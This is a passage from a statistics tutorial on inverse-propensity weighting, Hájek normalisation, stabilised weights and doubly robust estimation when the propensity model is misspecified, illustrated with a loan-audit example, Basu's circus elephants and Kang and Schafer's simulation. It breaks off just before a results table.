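# Inverse-propensity weighting and targeted estimation when the propensity model is wrong

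## The problem: estimating an average when outcomes are missing for a reason

Inverse-propensity weighting (IPW) estimates a population's average outcome when the outcome is observed for only some of its members. For example, a hospital learns how a drug works only in the patients who took it, a bank learns who repays only among the borrowers it approved, and a film service gets ratings only for the films it showed people. IPW weights each observed case by the inverse of its probability of being observed, so a case of a rarely observed kind also represents similar cases that were not observed. Survey statisticians devised the method for samples whose selection probabilities they had set themselves. Most people who use it today have to estimate those probabilities from data, and the estimates can be wrong.

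### A lender that sees half the outcomes

Suppose a lender wants to audit a model that predicts which loan applicants will default, to find out how often its predictions are wrong. There are 1,000 applicants, 500 of type A and 500 of type B. The lender has each applicant's type on file; it could be, for example, whether their credit history is long or short. The model is wrong for 10% of type A applicants and 30% of type B applicants, so its true error rate over all applicants is 20%.

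The lender cannot see that figure because it finds out whether a prediction was right only by granting the loan and waiting. It approves type A applicants with probability 0.8 and type B applicants with probability 0.2. Of the 400 type A applicants it approves, 40 were wrongly predicted, as were 30 of the 100 approved type B applicants. The error rate among approved applicants is therefore 70/500, or 0.14. This makes the model look better than it is, because the lender mostly approved type A applicants, for whom the model is more often right.

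In symbols, let Y be the outcome (here 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right), T = 1 if Y is observed and 0 if not, and X the covariates, meaning whatever is on record about every unit, observed or not. The target is the population mean μ = E[Y]. Write m(X) for the true mean of Y among units with covariates X, and π(X) for the probability that such a unit has its outcome observed. Provided that X accounts for any link between selection and outcome, the average of the observed outcomes misses the target by

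E[Y | T = 1] − μ = Cov(π(X), m(X)) / E[π(X)].

For the lender, dividing the covariance of −0.03 by the average approval chance of 0.5 gives −0.06, the gap between 0.14 and 0.20. The expression does not include sample size, so a lender with a million applicants would still get 0.14, only more precisely. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, make the general point that the observed average is a sound estimate of the mean among the observed, but no estimate of the population mean is sound under every way in which outcomes might go missing. Estimating the population mean therefore requires some assumption about the selection.

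Real gaps can be much wider. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studied 59,593 applications for small loans from Monedo, a lender in Spain. Of the 39,579 loans Monedo approved through its usual process, 39% went bad, meaning they were delinquent for at least three consecutive months. Monedo also approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused, and 66% of those loans went bad. In a simulated lending business, the paper also estimated the default rate among applicants that a scoring model would approve. The estimate was about 1.4% using only past approvals and about 21% using a representative sample of applicants.

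### Why weighting by 1/π recovers the mean

Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, gave π(X) its usual name, the propensity score. They defined it as the probability that a unit receives a treatment, given its observed covariates. Here "treatment" can also mean approval for a loan, an answer to a survey or any other event that lets us observe the outcome.

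The weighted estimate, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, multiplies each observed outcome by 1/π(X), adds up the products and divides by n, the total number of units, observed and unobserved. A common variant, the Hájek estimator, divides by the sum of the weights instead. An approved applicant of type A gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and one of type B gets 1/0.2 = 5.

| Type | Applicants | Approved | Errors among approved | Weight | Weighted errors |
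|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 400 | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| B | 500 | 100 | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 70 | | 200 |

The weighted errors add up to 200, and dividing by the 1,000 applicants gives 0.20, the correct answer. The weights add up to 1,000 because the 400 approved applicants of type A count as 500, and the 100 approved applicants of type B also count as 500.

The general result is the identity E[TY/π(X)] = μ, and its proof takes two steps. First hold the covariates fixed. Among units with the same X, the average of TY is the chance of being observed times the average outcome, so

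E[TY/π(X) | X] = π(X) m(X) / π(X) = m(X).

Then average over the whole population's covariates:

E[m(X)] = μ.

The first step uses two assumptions. Splitting the average of TY into a product requires that selection be independent of the outcome among units with the same covariates (Y ⊥ T | X). This assumption is called no unmeasured confounding. Dividing by π(X) requires that π(X) > 0 for every kind of unit in the population, which is called overlap, or positivity. Rosenbaum and Rubin called the two assumptions together "strong ignorability".

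A lender with two types of applicant could estimate π(X) for each type as the share approved, so 400 approvals among 500 applicants would give 0.8. But as Rosenbaum and Rubin noted, unless the covariates take only a few values, most combinations occur once or not at all, and the observed share of treated units at a combination that occurs once is always 0 or 1. The Monedo data, for example, have 2,409 recorded features per application. Analysts therefore fit a model, very often a logistic regression of T on X, and use its fitted value π̂(X) in place of π(X). The identity is not guaranteed to hold after this substitution.

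### A treatment effect is two missing-data problems

Much of the theory comes from research on the effects of treatments. In the standard formulation, each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The effect of the treatment on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because the patient either received the treatment or did not. *Causal Inference* (Ding and Li, 2017) therefore treats the whole field as a missing-data problem, in which at least half of the potential outcomes are always missing and the process that assigns treatments also determines which ones.

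The average effect is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. Its first term is the mean of an outcome visible only in treated patients, which is the lender's problem with another vocabulary, and its second is the mean of an outcome visible only in the untreated. With treated patients weighted by 1/π(X) and untreated ones by 1/(1 − π(X)),

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = E[TY/π(X)] − E[(1 − T)Y/(1 − π(X))].

Overlap must now hold on both sides, 0 < π(X) < 1, and one patient's treatment must not affect another patient's outcome. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, a reply to Kang and Schafer, approved of working with the single mean because it is equivalent to the mean of one potential outcome and the notation is simpler. Results about one mean extend to treatment effects when they are applied to each of the two potential outcomes. The lender's problem also concerns a potential outcome, because the missing value for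 a refused applicant is whether the model would have been right had the loan gone ahead.

### How far the assumptions can be trusted

Random assignment ensures by design that there is no unmeasured confounding. Without it, Ding and Li point out, the data cannot confirm this assumption, because the outcomes needed to test it are the missing ones. Researchers on missing data call outcomes "missing completely at random" if selection is purely random, "missing at random" if selection depends only on recorded data, and "missing not at random" if it depends on the outcome even after accounting for the recorded data. IPW with a correct propensity model handles the first two cases.

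Overlap is easier to examine, since an analyst can look at the fitted propensities. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates structural failures of overlap from random ones. A structural failure comes from inherent differences between the groups in the population. If a lender never approves a certain kind of applicant, for example, no amount of data from that lender will identify the average over all applicants. Random failures arise by chance in a finite sample or from a badly specified propensity model. The average can still be estimated, though extreme weights may make the estimate very imprecise. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also points out that if some units have no chance of receiving a treatment, it is hard to say what their outcome under it would mean.

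Theorists usually require strict overlap, which means that π(X) is not just positive but stays above some fixed floor η (and below 1 − η for a treatment effect). The floor limits the variance of the weighted estimate. If the propensities are known, this variance is (E[Y²/π(X)] − μ²)/n, which grows without limit as propensities approach zero where outcomes are not negligible. Even in the lender's mild case, the weighted estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.028 across repeated samples of 1,000 applicants, compared with 0.013 if the lender could see every outcome. Type B accounts for over nine-tenths of the E[Y²/π(X)] term.

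It can also be hard to satisfy both assumptions at once. Recording more about each unit makes X more likely to contain everything that drove the selection, but it also makes the selection easier to predict, and a perfectly predictable selection has propensities of 0 and 1. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows how demanding strict overlap becomes as covariates are added. If it holds with floor η, no classifier can use the covariates to guess who received the treatment with accuracy above 1 − η, however many covariates there are. A single covariate is enough to violate strict overlap if it follows normal distributions with different means or variances in the two groups.

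These assumptions can conflict in automated lending. Kozodoi and colleagues regard Monedo's fully automated approvals as a sign that recorded attributes explain most of the selection, which supports the first assumption. But a fixed scorecard that refuses everyone beyond a cutoff gives those applicants a propensity of zero. Monedo's randomly approved loans are valuable because they supply outcomes for such applicants, which weighting cannot do.

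### Three ways a propensity can be wrong

The first is the wrong functional form. The right covariates are in the model, but the fitted curve cannot bend the way the true one does. Waernbaum and Pazzagli (2017), in *Model misspecification and bias for inverse probability weighting and doubly robust estimators*, give the example of a true propensity that depends on a covariate and its square through a logistic curve, while the analyst fits a probit curve (a similar S-shape) without the square. As data accumulate the fitted model settles down, but on the wrong values. Let r(X) be the true propensity divided by the value on which the fitted one settles. The weighted estimate then approaches E[r(X) m(X)] in place of μ, so its bias is

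E[(r(X) − 1) m(X)].

The weights are too small where r(X) is below 1 and too large where it is above 1. Suppose the lender's model is too inflexible and gives 0.7 for type A and 0.3 for type B. Then r(X) is 1.14 for A and 0.67 for B, and the weights are 1.43 and 3.33. The estimated error rate is about 0.157, which is only a little more than a quarter of the way from 0.14 to 0.20.

Letting a flexible algorithm choose the form of the propensity model does not remove the danger. Das, Salam and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Propensity Score Models and Causal Estimators in Observational Studies*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 200 units with a true treatment effect of 2. With all the relevant covariates in the model, IPW estimates averaged 2.08 when the propensities came from logistic regression and 2.68 when they came from random forests. They attribute such failures to unstable weights,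 but the random-forest estimates varied only half as much as the logistic ones and clustered around a wrong value.

A second kind of error occurs when selection also depends on an unrecorded factor that affects the outcome. The weights are then wrong even if the fitted model reproduces π(X) exactly. Kozodoi and colleagues mention loan officers who overrule the scorecard, for example to refuse an applicant with a court judgment for debt, and features of an old scorecard that privacy rules have since made unavailable. Suppose that half of the lender's type B applicants have steady jobs, which loan officers learn in conversation but don't record. Officers approve 36% of these applicants and 4% of the rest, and the model is wrong about 20% of the first group and 40% of the second. Type B as a whole still has an approval rate of 0.2 and an error rate of 0.3. But the 100 approved applicants of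 type B now include only 22 errors, and with the weight of 5 the lender estimates the overall error rate at 0.16. The correct weights would have been about 2.8 for those with steady jobs and 25 for the others. The lender can't detect the problem from its records, because the weights still add up to 1,000 and the fitted propensities match the approval rates of both types.

Leaving out a recorded confounder causes the same problem, though an analyst can fix it. When Das and colleagues dropped two of their nine confounders from the propensity model and added two unnecessary interaction terms, the logistic IPW estimate fell from 2.08 to 1.54. With strongly correlated covariates, it fell from 2.01 to 1.36.

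The third source of error is a poor fit where propensities are tiny, because even a slight misfit there can change the weight substantially. The weight is the reciprocal of the propensity π, so a small error δ in the propensity changes the weight by roughly δ/π². If the model underestimates a propensity of 0.8 by 0.005, the weight rises from 1.25 to 1.26. The same error at a propensity of 0.01 raises the weight from 100 to 200. If the lender approved only 1% of type B, it would have about five such cases to learn from. Each wrong prediction among the five would add 0.10 to the estimated error rate with the correct weight of 100, but 0.20, as much as the whole true rate, with a weight of 200.

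Kang and Schafer observe that survey designers normally choose selection probabilities that keep such weights from becoming too large, but nobody chooses the probabilities when people fail to respond. The largest weights fall on the observed units that most resemble the unobserved ones. Those units provide the best information about the missing outcomes, so an analyst who deletes them to stabilize the estimate loses the information the weighting was meant to use.

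## Dividing by the sum of the weights, 1952–2003

Long before anyone had to estimate a propensity, survey statisticians found that inverse-propensity weighting could give absurd estimates even when they knew the selection probabilities exactly. They addressed this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the sample size, which also removes one of the two errors that a wrong propensity model causes.

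### Fifty elephants

Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, set out a general way to estimate from samples in which units have unequal chances of selection. A survey of farms, for example, might draw large farms more often because they produce most of the harvest. The estimator for a population total is the weighted sum, without dividing by n.

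The estimate is unbiased for any set of positive selection probabilities: its average over all the samples the design could produce equals the true total. The estimate from a single sample can still be far from that total. If the probabilities are proportional to the outcome, every ratio of outcome to probability is the same, and every sample of a given size yields the right total. Nobody knows the outcomes beforehand, so Horvitz and Thompson discussed two schemes for choosing the probabilities using a supplementary variable, which for farms might be acreage. Lehtonen and Veijanen (2009) call the estimator nearly optimal among weighted sums when the outcome is proportional to the variable that sets the probabilities, but very inefficient when the line relating the two has an intercept far from zero.

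Basu (1971), in *The Circus Example*, imagined a case in which the selection probabilities were almost unrelated to the outcome. A circus owner wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants but is willing to weigh only one. An elephant called Sambo was of average weight three years ago, and the trainer thinks this is still true, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this method is biased, and they compromise on a random draw that selects Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4900. The draw picks Sambo, but the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total is Sambo's weight times 100/99, not times 50. If the draw had picked the big elephant, Jumbo, the estimate would have been Jumbo's weight times 4,900.

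Suppose every elephant weighs about 4 tonnes, so the herd weighs 200. The estimate is 4.04 tonnes in 99 draws out of 100 and 19,600 tonnes in the remaining one. Its average is 200 tonnes, with a standard deviation of about 1,950. *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) points out that the estimate is far from the true total in every possible sample. The statistician knows every propensity exactly, so no model is misspecified.

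### Hájek's reply

DasGupta (2011), in *Selected Works of Debabrata Basu*, reprints Basu's essay with the discussion that followed it. J. C. Koop blamed the choice of selection probabilities. If they had been proportional to the weights recorded three years earlier, and the elephants had all grown in proportion, the estimate would have had no variance. Basu answered that a surveyor can fix only one set of selection probabilities but usually has to estimate many totals. Koop's advice also doesn't help an analyst with missing outcomes, because the selection has already happened. The lender's selection probabilities are even the opposite of what Koop recommended, because the applicants it is most likely to approve are those for whom its model is least often wrong.

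Jaroslav Hájek proposed changing the estimator. Suppose a known quantity A, such as each elephant's old weight, is roughly proportional to the outcome. Hájek estimated the total as

(population total of A) × (Σ Y/π) / (Σ A/π),

with both sums taken over the sampled units. This, Hájek remarked, "would save the statistician's circus job". With a single elephant in the sample the selection probability cancels, and the estimate is the herd's old total multiplied by that elephant's growth since.

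When there is no such quantity, A can be 1 for every unit. Dividing by the population size then gives the estimator of the mean that now bears Hájek's name. In the notation for missing outcomes, the two estimators are

Horvitz–Thompson: (1/n) Σ TY/π̂(X)

Hájek: [Σ TY/π̂(X)] / [Σ T/π̂(X)].

The Hájek denominator estimates the number of units even when the analyst already knows it. Because the estimator is a ratio of two random quantities, it has a small bias in finite samples, which disappears as the sample grows if the propensities are correct. Hájek accepted this bias, since he valued unbiasedness only because a large bias makes any estimate poor.

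Basu saw no particular merit in the proposal. A surveyor who knows that the elephants have grown in proportion can multiply the old total by Sambo's growth without using selection probabilities. The two methods give the same number for a sample of one elephant, but they differ in larger samples when selection is related to the outcome. The lender's unweighted error rate stays near 0.14, whereas the Hájek estimate with the correct propensities approaches 0.20.

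### Adding a constant to every outcome

Basu's essay, in DasGupta's collection, also examines what happens when the origin of the measuring scale moves. If every outcome rises by a constant c, the population mean rises by c, and an estimate of it ought to do the same. The Hájek estimate always does. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate rises by

c × (sum of the weights) / n,

which is the right amount only if the weights happen to add up to n. Suppose the circus had a scale that showed only the excess over 3 tonnes. For Sambo it would read 1 tonne, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the herd's total excess would be 1.01 tonnes. Adding back 3 tonnes for each of the 50 elephants gives 151 tonnes. An ordinary scale gave 4.

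Even with correct propensities, the lender has a milder form of the problem, because the number of approvals varies by chance. Suppose it approves the expected 400 applicants of type A but 110 of type B instead of the expected 100, and 33 of the predictions for those 110 are wrong. Each approved applicant of type B has a weight of 5, so the 110 count as 550 and all the weights add up to 1,050. The Horvitz–Thompson estimates are then 0.215 for the share of wrong predictions and 0.835 for the share of right ones, which add up to 1.05. The Hájek estimates are 0.205 and 0.795, which add up to 1. The sum of the weights has a standard deviation of about 46 in this example, so a sum 50 above the expected 1,000 is ordinary.

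Khan and Ugander (2021), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, use a more extreme case to explain why the division reduces variance. Ten units all have an outcome of 1. Nine have a propensity of 0.5 and one has a propensity of 0.00001. If the sample contains four of the nine and not the rare unit, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is 0.8. If the sample also contains the rare unit, its weight of 100,000 raises the estimate to about 10,000. The Hájek estimate includes that weight in the denominator too, so it is 1 in both cases.

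Khan and Ugander also give the variance that selection contributes in large samples when the propensities are known. For the Horvitz–Thompson estimator it is

E[((1 − π(X))/π(X)) Y²] / n,

and for the Hájek estimator Y − μ takes the place of Y. What matters for the Hájek estimator is therefore how far outcomes lie from their mean, while the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is also sensitive to how far they lie from zero. After adding the ordinary sampling variation among applicants, the lender's estimated error rate has a standard deviation of 0.028 without normalisation and 0.025 with it. If the lender estimates the share of correct predictions from the same records, the figures are 0.041 and 0.025. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator has the smaller variance only when large outcomes go with large propensities strongly enough, as in the surveys for which its inventors designed it.

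Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, read the circus story as a lesson about trading bias for variance. They call it a "weak paradox" and conclude that a weighted estimator can have excellent large-sample properties and still give a nonsensical estimate in a particular sample. They note the same weakness in importance sampling, a computing technique that averages random draws from one distribution with weights that make them represent another. A poor choice of distribution can make the variance very large, and dividing by the sum of the weights helps there too. In their simulations with known propensities, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator's mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) was 0.031 when success rates ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, and 0.012 when successes and failures were exchanged, so that the rates ranged from 0.1 to 0.4. The Hájek estimator's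 error was about 0.007 in both settings.

Datta and Polson also compare a Bayesian estimator that leaves out the propensities. It is close to the plain average of the observed outcomes, and it had the lowest error when selection was unrelated to the outcome. When the two are related, it has in large samples the same bias as the unweighted average, which gave the lender 0.14 instead of 0.20. Leaving out the propensities therefore suits the circus example, where the elephant most likely to be selected is an average one, but not an audit in which selection follows risk.

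Normalising with positive weights keeps the estimate within the range of the observed outcomes, but if one weight is much larger than the others, the estimate can depend almost entirely on a single outcome. If the ten outcomes in Khan and Ugander's example differed, the Hájek estimate would almost equal the rare unit's outcome whenever that unit appeared in the sample.

### Stabilised weights for treatments that change over time

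Epidemiologists developed a related method while working on a different problem. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) considers treatments that vary from day to day, such as the HIV drug zidovudine (AZT). The CD4 count, a measure of immune cells in the blood, predicts both whether a patient will start AZT and how long the patient will survive, so an analyst has to adjust for it. But earlier AZT treatment also changes later counts, so adding the counts to an ordinary regression will generally bias the estimated effect of the whole course of treatment. Weighting avoids this bias because it uses the counts only to calculate the weights.

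Robins and colleagues describe the weighted sample as a "pseudopopulation", in which a patient with a weight of 4 appears four times. In the pseudopopulation, the recorded covariates no longer predict treatment. The analyst can then fit a marginal structural model, which describes how the average potential outcome depends on the treatment, for example as a function of total dose.

When the covariates predict treatment closely, a few patients contribute enormous numbers of copies. Stabilised weights reduce this by putting the overall probability of the treatment in the numerator in place of 1. For a single yes-or-no treatment, a treated patient's weight becomes

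P(T = 1) / π(X),

and an untreated patient's becomes P(T = 0)/(1 − π(X)). If the covariates do not predict treatment at all, every stabilised weight is 1. Otherwise the weights vary around 1.

In this simplest case, stabilising doesn't change the estimated effect. A model with one mean for treated patients and another for untreated patients is "saturated", meaning it places no restriction on the two means. Weighted regression gives the Hájek estimate of each mean, which is a weighted sum of outcomes divided by the sum of the weights, so P(T = 1) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Robins and colleagues accordingly find the same variability with either kind of weight, and they attribute the remaining variability to a lack of information in the data.

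The numerator of the stabilised weights matters when the model uses the same parameters for patients on different treatments. One of the paper's examples has 16 possible daily doses of AZT and a dose-response curve with only two parameters. The overall probabilities do not cancel in this case, and the stabilised weights generally give a less variable estimate. For a continuous dose, the unstabilised weights have infinite variance and cannot be used.

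When treatment is repeated daily, each weight is a product of one factor per day and can grow very fast. If every patient has an 80% chance of treatment each day, whatever their health, the unstabilised weight after ten days is about 9.3 for a patient treated every day and about 9.8 million for a patient never treated. Both patients have a stabilised weight of 1. Robins and colleagues strongly recommend stabilised weights in such studies.

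The recommendation concerns variance and does not make the estimate less dependent on the propensity model. The model for the denominator of the weights must still be correct to avoid bias, although the model for the numerator need not be. Both kinds of weight also require overlap. In a study of an industrial chemical, employees who are off work have no chance of exposure, so Robins and colleagues advise against marginal structural models for such data.

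### Why estimated propensities can beat the true ones

Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003), in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score*, proved that in large samples, weighting by a sufficiently flexible estimate of the propensity attains the smallest variance possible without further assumptions. Weighting by the true propensity usually gives a larger variance, so even an analyst who knows the true propensities would generally do better to weight by estimated ones.

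The lender with 110 approved applicants of type B illustrates this. The true propensity of 0.2 gives each a weight of 5, so they count as 550 applicants, although the lender has only 500 of that type on file. The estimated propensity is 110/500, or 0.22, which gives a weight of about 4.55. The 110 then count as 500, their 33 errors count as 150, and the estimated error rate is 0.20. With the true propensities it was 0.215, or 0.205 after normalisation. Estimating the propensities corrects the number of applicants of each type, whereas dividing by the sum of the weights corrects only the total.

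In large samples the estimated propensities lower the variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator by

E[m(X)² (1 − π(X))/π(X)] / n.

This quantity cannot be negative, and it is largest where outcomes are common and propensities are small. For the lender, it lowers the standard deviation from 0.028 to 0.024, slightly below the 0.025 that normalisation achieves with the true propensities. The same effect makes some published confidence intervals wider than necessary. Robins and colleagues recommend "robust" intervals, which are computed as if the fitted weights were known and cover the true value at least 95% of the time. Computing narrower valid intervals takes some extra programming.

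These results do not show that an estimated propensity is better than the true one when the model is wrong. The theorem requires overlap, no unmeasured confounding, and an estimate that approaches the true propensity as data accumulate. Hirano, Imbens and Ridder met the last requirement with a logistic regression that gains terms as the sample grows. A lender that estimated a single approval rate of 0.5 and applied it to everyone would also be using an estimated propensity, and its answer would be 0.14.

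### What normalisation does under a wrong model

Suppose now that the fitted propensities settle on wrong values, so that the Horvitz–Thompson estimate approaches E[r(X) m(X)], where r(X) is again the ratio of the true propensity to the fitted one. The sum of the weights divided by n approaches E[r(X)], and the Hájek estimate therefore approaches E[r(X) m(X)]/E[r(X)]. Since the average of a product equals the covariance plus the product of the averages,

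E[r(X) m(X)] = Cov(r, m) + E[r] μ.

Subtracting μ from each limit gives the two biases:

Horvitz–Thompson bias = Cov(r, m) + (E[r] − 1) μ

Hájek bias = Cov(r, m) / E[r].

Normalisation removes the term (E[r] − 1)μ, which arises when the weights are too large or too small on average. It only divides the covariance by E[r]. The covariance arises when the model's proportional error differs between kinds of unit and is related to the outcome.

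The lender's example shows both errors. The table gives the estimates for several fitted models, using the original 400 approvals of type A and 100 of type B.

| Fitted propensity, A and B | r for A and B | Sum of weights | Error rate, Horvitz–Thompson | Error rate, Hájek | Share correct, Horvitz–Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 (true) | 1 and 1 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 2 and 2 | 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
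| 0.8 and 0.1 | 1 and 2 | 1,500 | 0.35 | 0.233 | 1.15 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.14 and 0.67 | 905 | 0.157 | 0.174 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 and 0.25 | 1.6 and 0.8 | 1,200 | 0.20 | 0.167 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 1.33 and 0.67 | 1,000 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.83 |

The fitted values 0.4 and 0.1 could come from a year in which the lender approved half as many applicants of each type. Every weight is then twice what it should be. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is twice the true error rate and puts the share of correct predictions at 160%, while the Hájek estimate is exactly right because r does not vary.

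If the estimated propensities are 0.8 and 0.1, the model is right about type A but halves the propensity of type B. The covariance is 0.05 and E[r] is 1.5, so the Horvitz–Thompson bias is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. Normalising reduces the bias to 0.05/1.5, or about 0.033. Most of the original bias came from the overall scale of the weights, even though the model was wrong for only one type.

Normalising can also make an estimate worse. With fitted values of 0.5 and 0.25, the covariance of −0.04 and the scale error of +0.04 cancel, so the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the error rate is exactly right. Normalising removes the scale error but leaves the covariance, and the Hájek estimate falls to 0.167. The accuracy of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate depends, however, on how the lender codes the outcome. If the lender uses the same weights to estimate the share of correct predictions, the Horvitz–Thompson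 estimate is 100% and the Hájek estimate is 83%. Recoding the outcome changes the scale error, which offsets the covariance only by luck.

The sum of the weights is a useful check, because dividing it by n estimates E[r]. A sum of 2,000 for 1,000 applicants is clear evidence that something is wrong. A model can match the overall approval rate and still give the wrong sum. For example, the fitted values 0.7 and 0.3 average 0.5, the correct rate, but the weights add up to 905. A wrong model can also give the correct sum. With fitted values of 0.6 and 0.3, the weights add up to exactly 1,000, so normalisation changes nothing and both estimates are 0.167. The lender can detect this error only by adding up the weights separately for each type, which gives about 667 weighted applicants of type A and 333 of type B, against 500 of each on file.

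## Doubly robust estimation and the simulation that tested it, 1976–2007

The Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimators use the covariates only to calculate weights, although the covariates often predict the outcome too. A lender can use its past loans to estimate how often its model is wrong for each type of applicant, and average those rates over everyone who applied. A doubly robust estimator combines such predictions with inverse-propensity weights. In large samples it is right if either the predictions or the propensities are right. Survey statisticians proposed one in 1976, and biostatisticians independently derived the same formula in 1994. In 2007 Kang and Schafer showed in a simulation that when both models are moderately wrong, a doubly robust estimator can do far worse than either prediction or weighting alone.

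### Correcting predictions with weighted errors

An outcome model m̂(X) predicts the outcome from the covariates. An analyst fits it to the units with observed outcomes, then averages its predictions over all n units to get the regression estimate of μ. This estimate needs no propensities, but it depends on the model predicting well for kinds of units whose outcomes are rarely observed.

Kang and Schafer trace the remedy to the survey statisticians Cassel, Särndal and Wretman, who in 1976 proposed estimating the average error of the predictions and adding it back. The errors Y − m̂(X) are visible only for observed units, so their average is itself a missing-outcome problem, which weighting can handle. The estimator is

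(1/n) Σ m̂(X) + (1/n) Σ [T/π̂(X)] (Y − m̂(X)).

Suppose the lender takes its predictions from an old audit that put the model's error rate at 10% for type A and 20% for type B. The true rates are 10% and 30%, so the average prediction of 0.15 is too low. The lender expects 40 errors among the 400 approved applicants of type A and finds 40. It expects 20 among the 100 approved applicants of type B and finds 30. With the correct weight of 5, the ten unexpected errors count as 50, or 0.05 of the 1,000 applicants. Adding this to the average prediction gives a corrected estimate of 0.20.

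In a designed survey the propensities are known, so the correction works no matter how poor the predictions are. Survey statisticians therefore called the estimator simply "robust". In 1983 Cassel, Särndal and Wretman suggested using estimated propensities in the same formula when some people do not respond.

Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao reached the formula in 1994 from the other direction, by trying to make IPW more precise. Write w for T/π̂(X), which is the weight of an observed unit and zero for any other. If the propensities are right, w averages 1 among units with the same covariates, and (1 − w)h(X) averages zero whatever function h is. An analyst can therefore add this term to the weighted outcomes without introducing bias:

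(1/n) Σ [wY + (1 − w)h(X)].

The extra term gives the method its name, augmented inverse-propensity weighting (AIPW). The choice of h affects only the variance, and the best choice is the true mean m(X). Replacing m(X) with m̂(X) gives the survey formula with its terms rearranged.

When both models are right, the variance of AIPW in large samples is

(Var(m(X)) + E[Var(Y | X)/π(X)]) / n.

Tan (2007), in *Understanding OR, PS and DR*, notes that this is the smallest variance any well-behaved estimator can reach without further assumptions. For the lender, it corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.024. Weighting by estimated propensities alone gives the same figure, because with only two types the estimated propensities already use all the information in the covariates. The gain over weighting alone can be large when there are many covariates and they predict the outcome well. Small propensities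 still raise the bound, and Tan stresses that this problem affects every method, although it shows up in different ways.

### Why one correct model is enough

Let m̂(X) and r(X) now stand for the values they approach as data accumulate. Among units with the same covariates, the weighted prediction error averages r(X)(m(X) − m̂(X)). The AIPW estimate therefore approaches E[m̂(X)] + E[r(X)(m(X) − m̂(X))], and subtracting μ = E[m(X)] leaves

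AIPW bias = E[(m̂(X) − m(X))(1 − r(X))].

The first factor is zero everywhere if the outcome model is right, and the second if the propensity model is right. Either model being right is enough to remove the bias, a property called double robustness. The models can even be right for different kinds of unit, as long as at least one is right for each kind.

Bang and Robins concluded from this in 2005 that the estimator will have little bias if either model is nearly correct, which "argues for its routine use". In the same passage, which Kang and Schafer quote, they wrote that the estimator gives the analyst "two chances to get nearly correct inferences".

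The formula also shows how the correction can increase the error. If the fitted propensity is too high, r lies between 0 and 1, and the correction removes only part of the prediction error. If the fitted propensity is too low, r exceeds 1, with no upper limit, and the correction overshoots. Once r passes 2, the error for that kind of unit is larger than before the correction and has the opposite sign.

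The lender reaches that turning point if it keeps the old predictions of 0.10 and 0.20 but uses fitted propensities of 0.8 and 0.1. Each approved type B applicant then has a weight of 10 instead of 5, so the ten unexpected errors count as 100. They raise the estimate from 0.15 to 0.25, which is as far above the truth as the predictions alone were below it. If the fitted propensity for type B were 0.02, the errors would count as 500 and the estimate would be 0.65.

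Dividing the correction by the sum of the weights, as Hájek did with the outcomes, limits the overshoot. In the case with propensities of 0.8 and 0.1 the weights add up to 1,500, so the correction is 100/1,500 and the estimate is 0.217. The bias of this normalised version is

Cov(r(X), m(X) − m̂(X)) / E[r(X)].

The Hájek bias has the same form, with m(X) in place of m(X) − m̂(X). Good predictions therefore help by leaving less of the outcome to correlate with the propensity errors. For the lender, they reduce the estimate from 0.233 to 0.217.

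### Two models that look right

Kang and Schafer wanted to know what happens in the ordinary case where neither model is true but both are reasonable. They based their simulation loosely on a study of dieting and body-mass index among high-school students, in which they treated the dieters' later body mass as missing to estimate what it would have been without dieting.

Each simulated unit has four independent covariates z₁ to z₄, drawn from the standard normal distribution. The outcome is

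Y = 210 + 27.4z₁ + 13.7z₂ + 13.7z₃ + 13.7z₄ + ε,

where ε is standard normal noise, and the chance of observing it is

π = 1 / (1 + exp(z₁ − 0.5z₂ + 0.25z₃ + 0.1z₄)).

Half the outcomes are missing on average. The population mean is 210, the mean among observed units is 200 and the mean among the rest is 220. An analyst who had the z's could fit both models correctly with an ordinary linear and an ordinary logistic regression. Kang and Schafer instead gave the analyst four distorted versions:

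x₁ = exp(z₁/2)

x₂ = z₂/(1 + exp(z₁)) + 10

x₃ = (z₁z₃/25 + 0.6)³

x₄ = (z₂ + z₄ + 20)².

These contain the same information, so there is no unmeasured confounding. But Kang and Schafer remark that only "divine revelation" would lead anyone to the right formulas. The natural choice is to use the x's as they are, and the usual checks give little reason to doubt it. In a sample of 200 units, the linear regression explained 81% of the variance of the observed outcomes, the same share as in the dieting data. Its residuals showed no obvious outliers and little sign of curvature. The logistic regression passed a test of its functional form. The fitted values of each wrong model correlated at about 0.9 with those of the right one.

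Kang and Schafer drew 1,000 samples at each of two sizes, 200 and 1,000 units. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared distance from 210. For the larger samples, it also gives the median absolute error, which a few very bad estimates barely affect.

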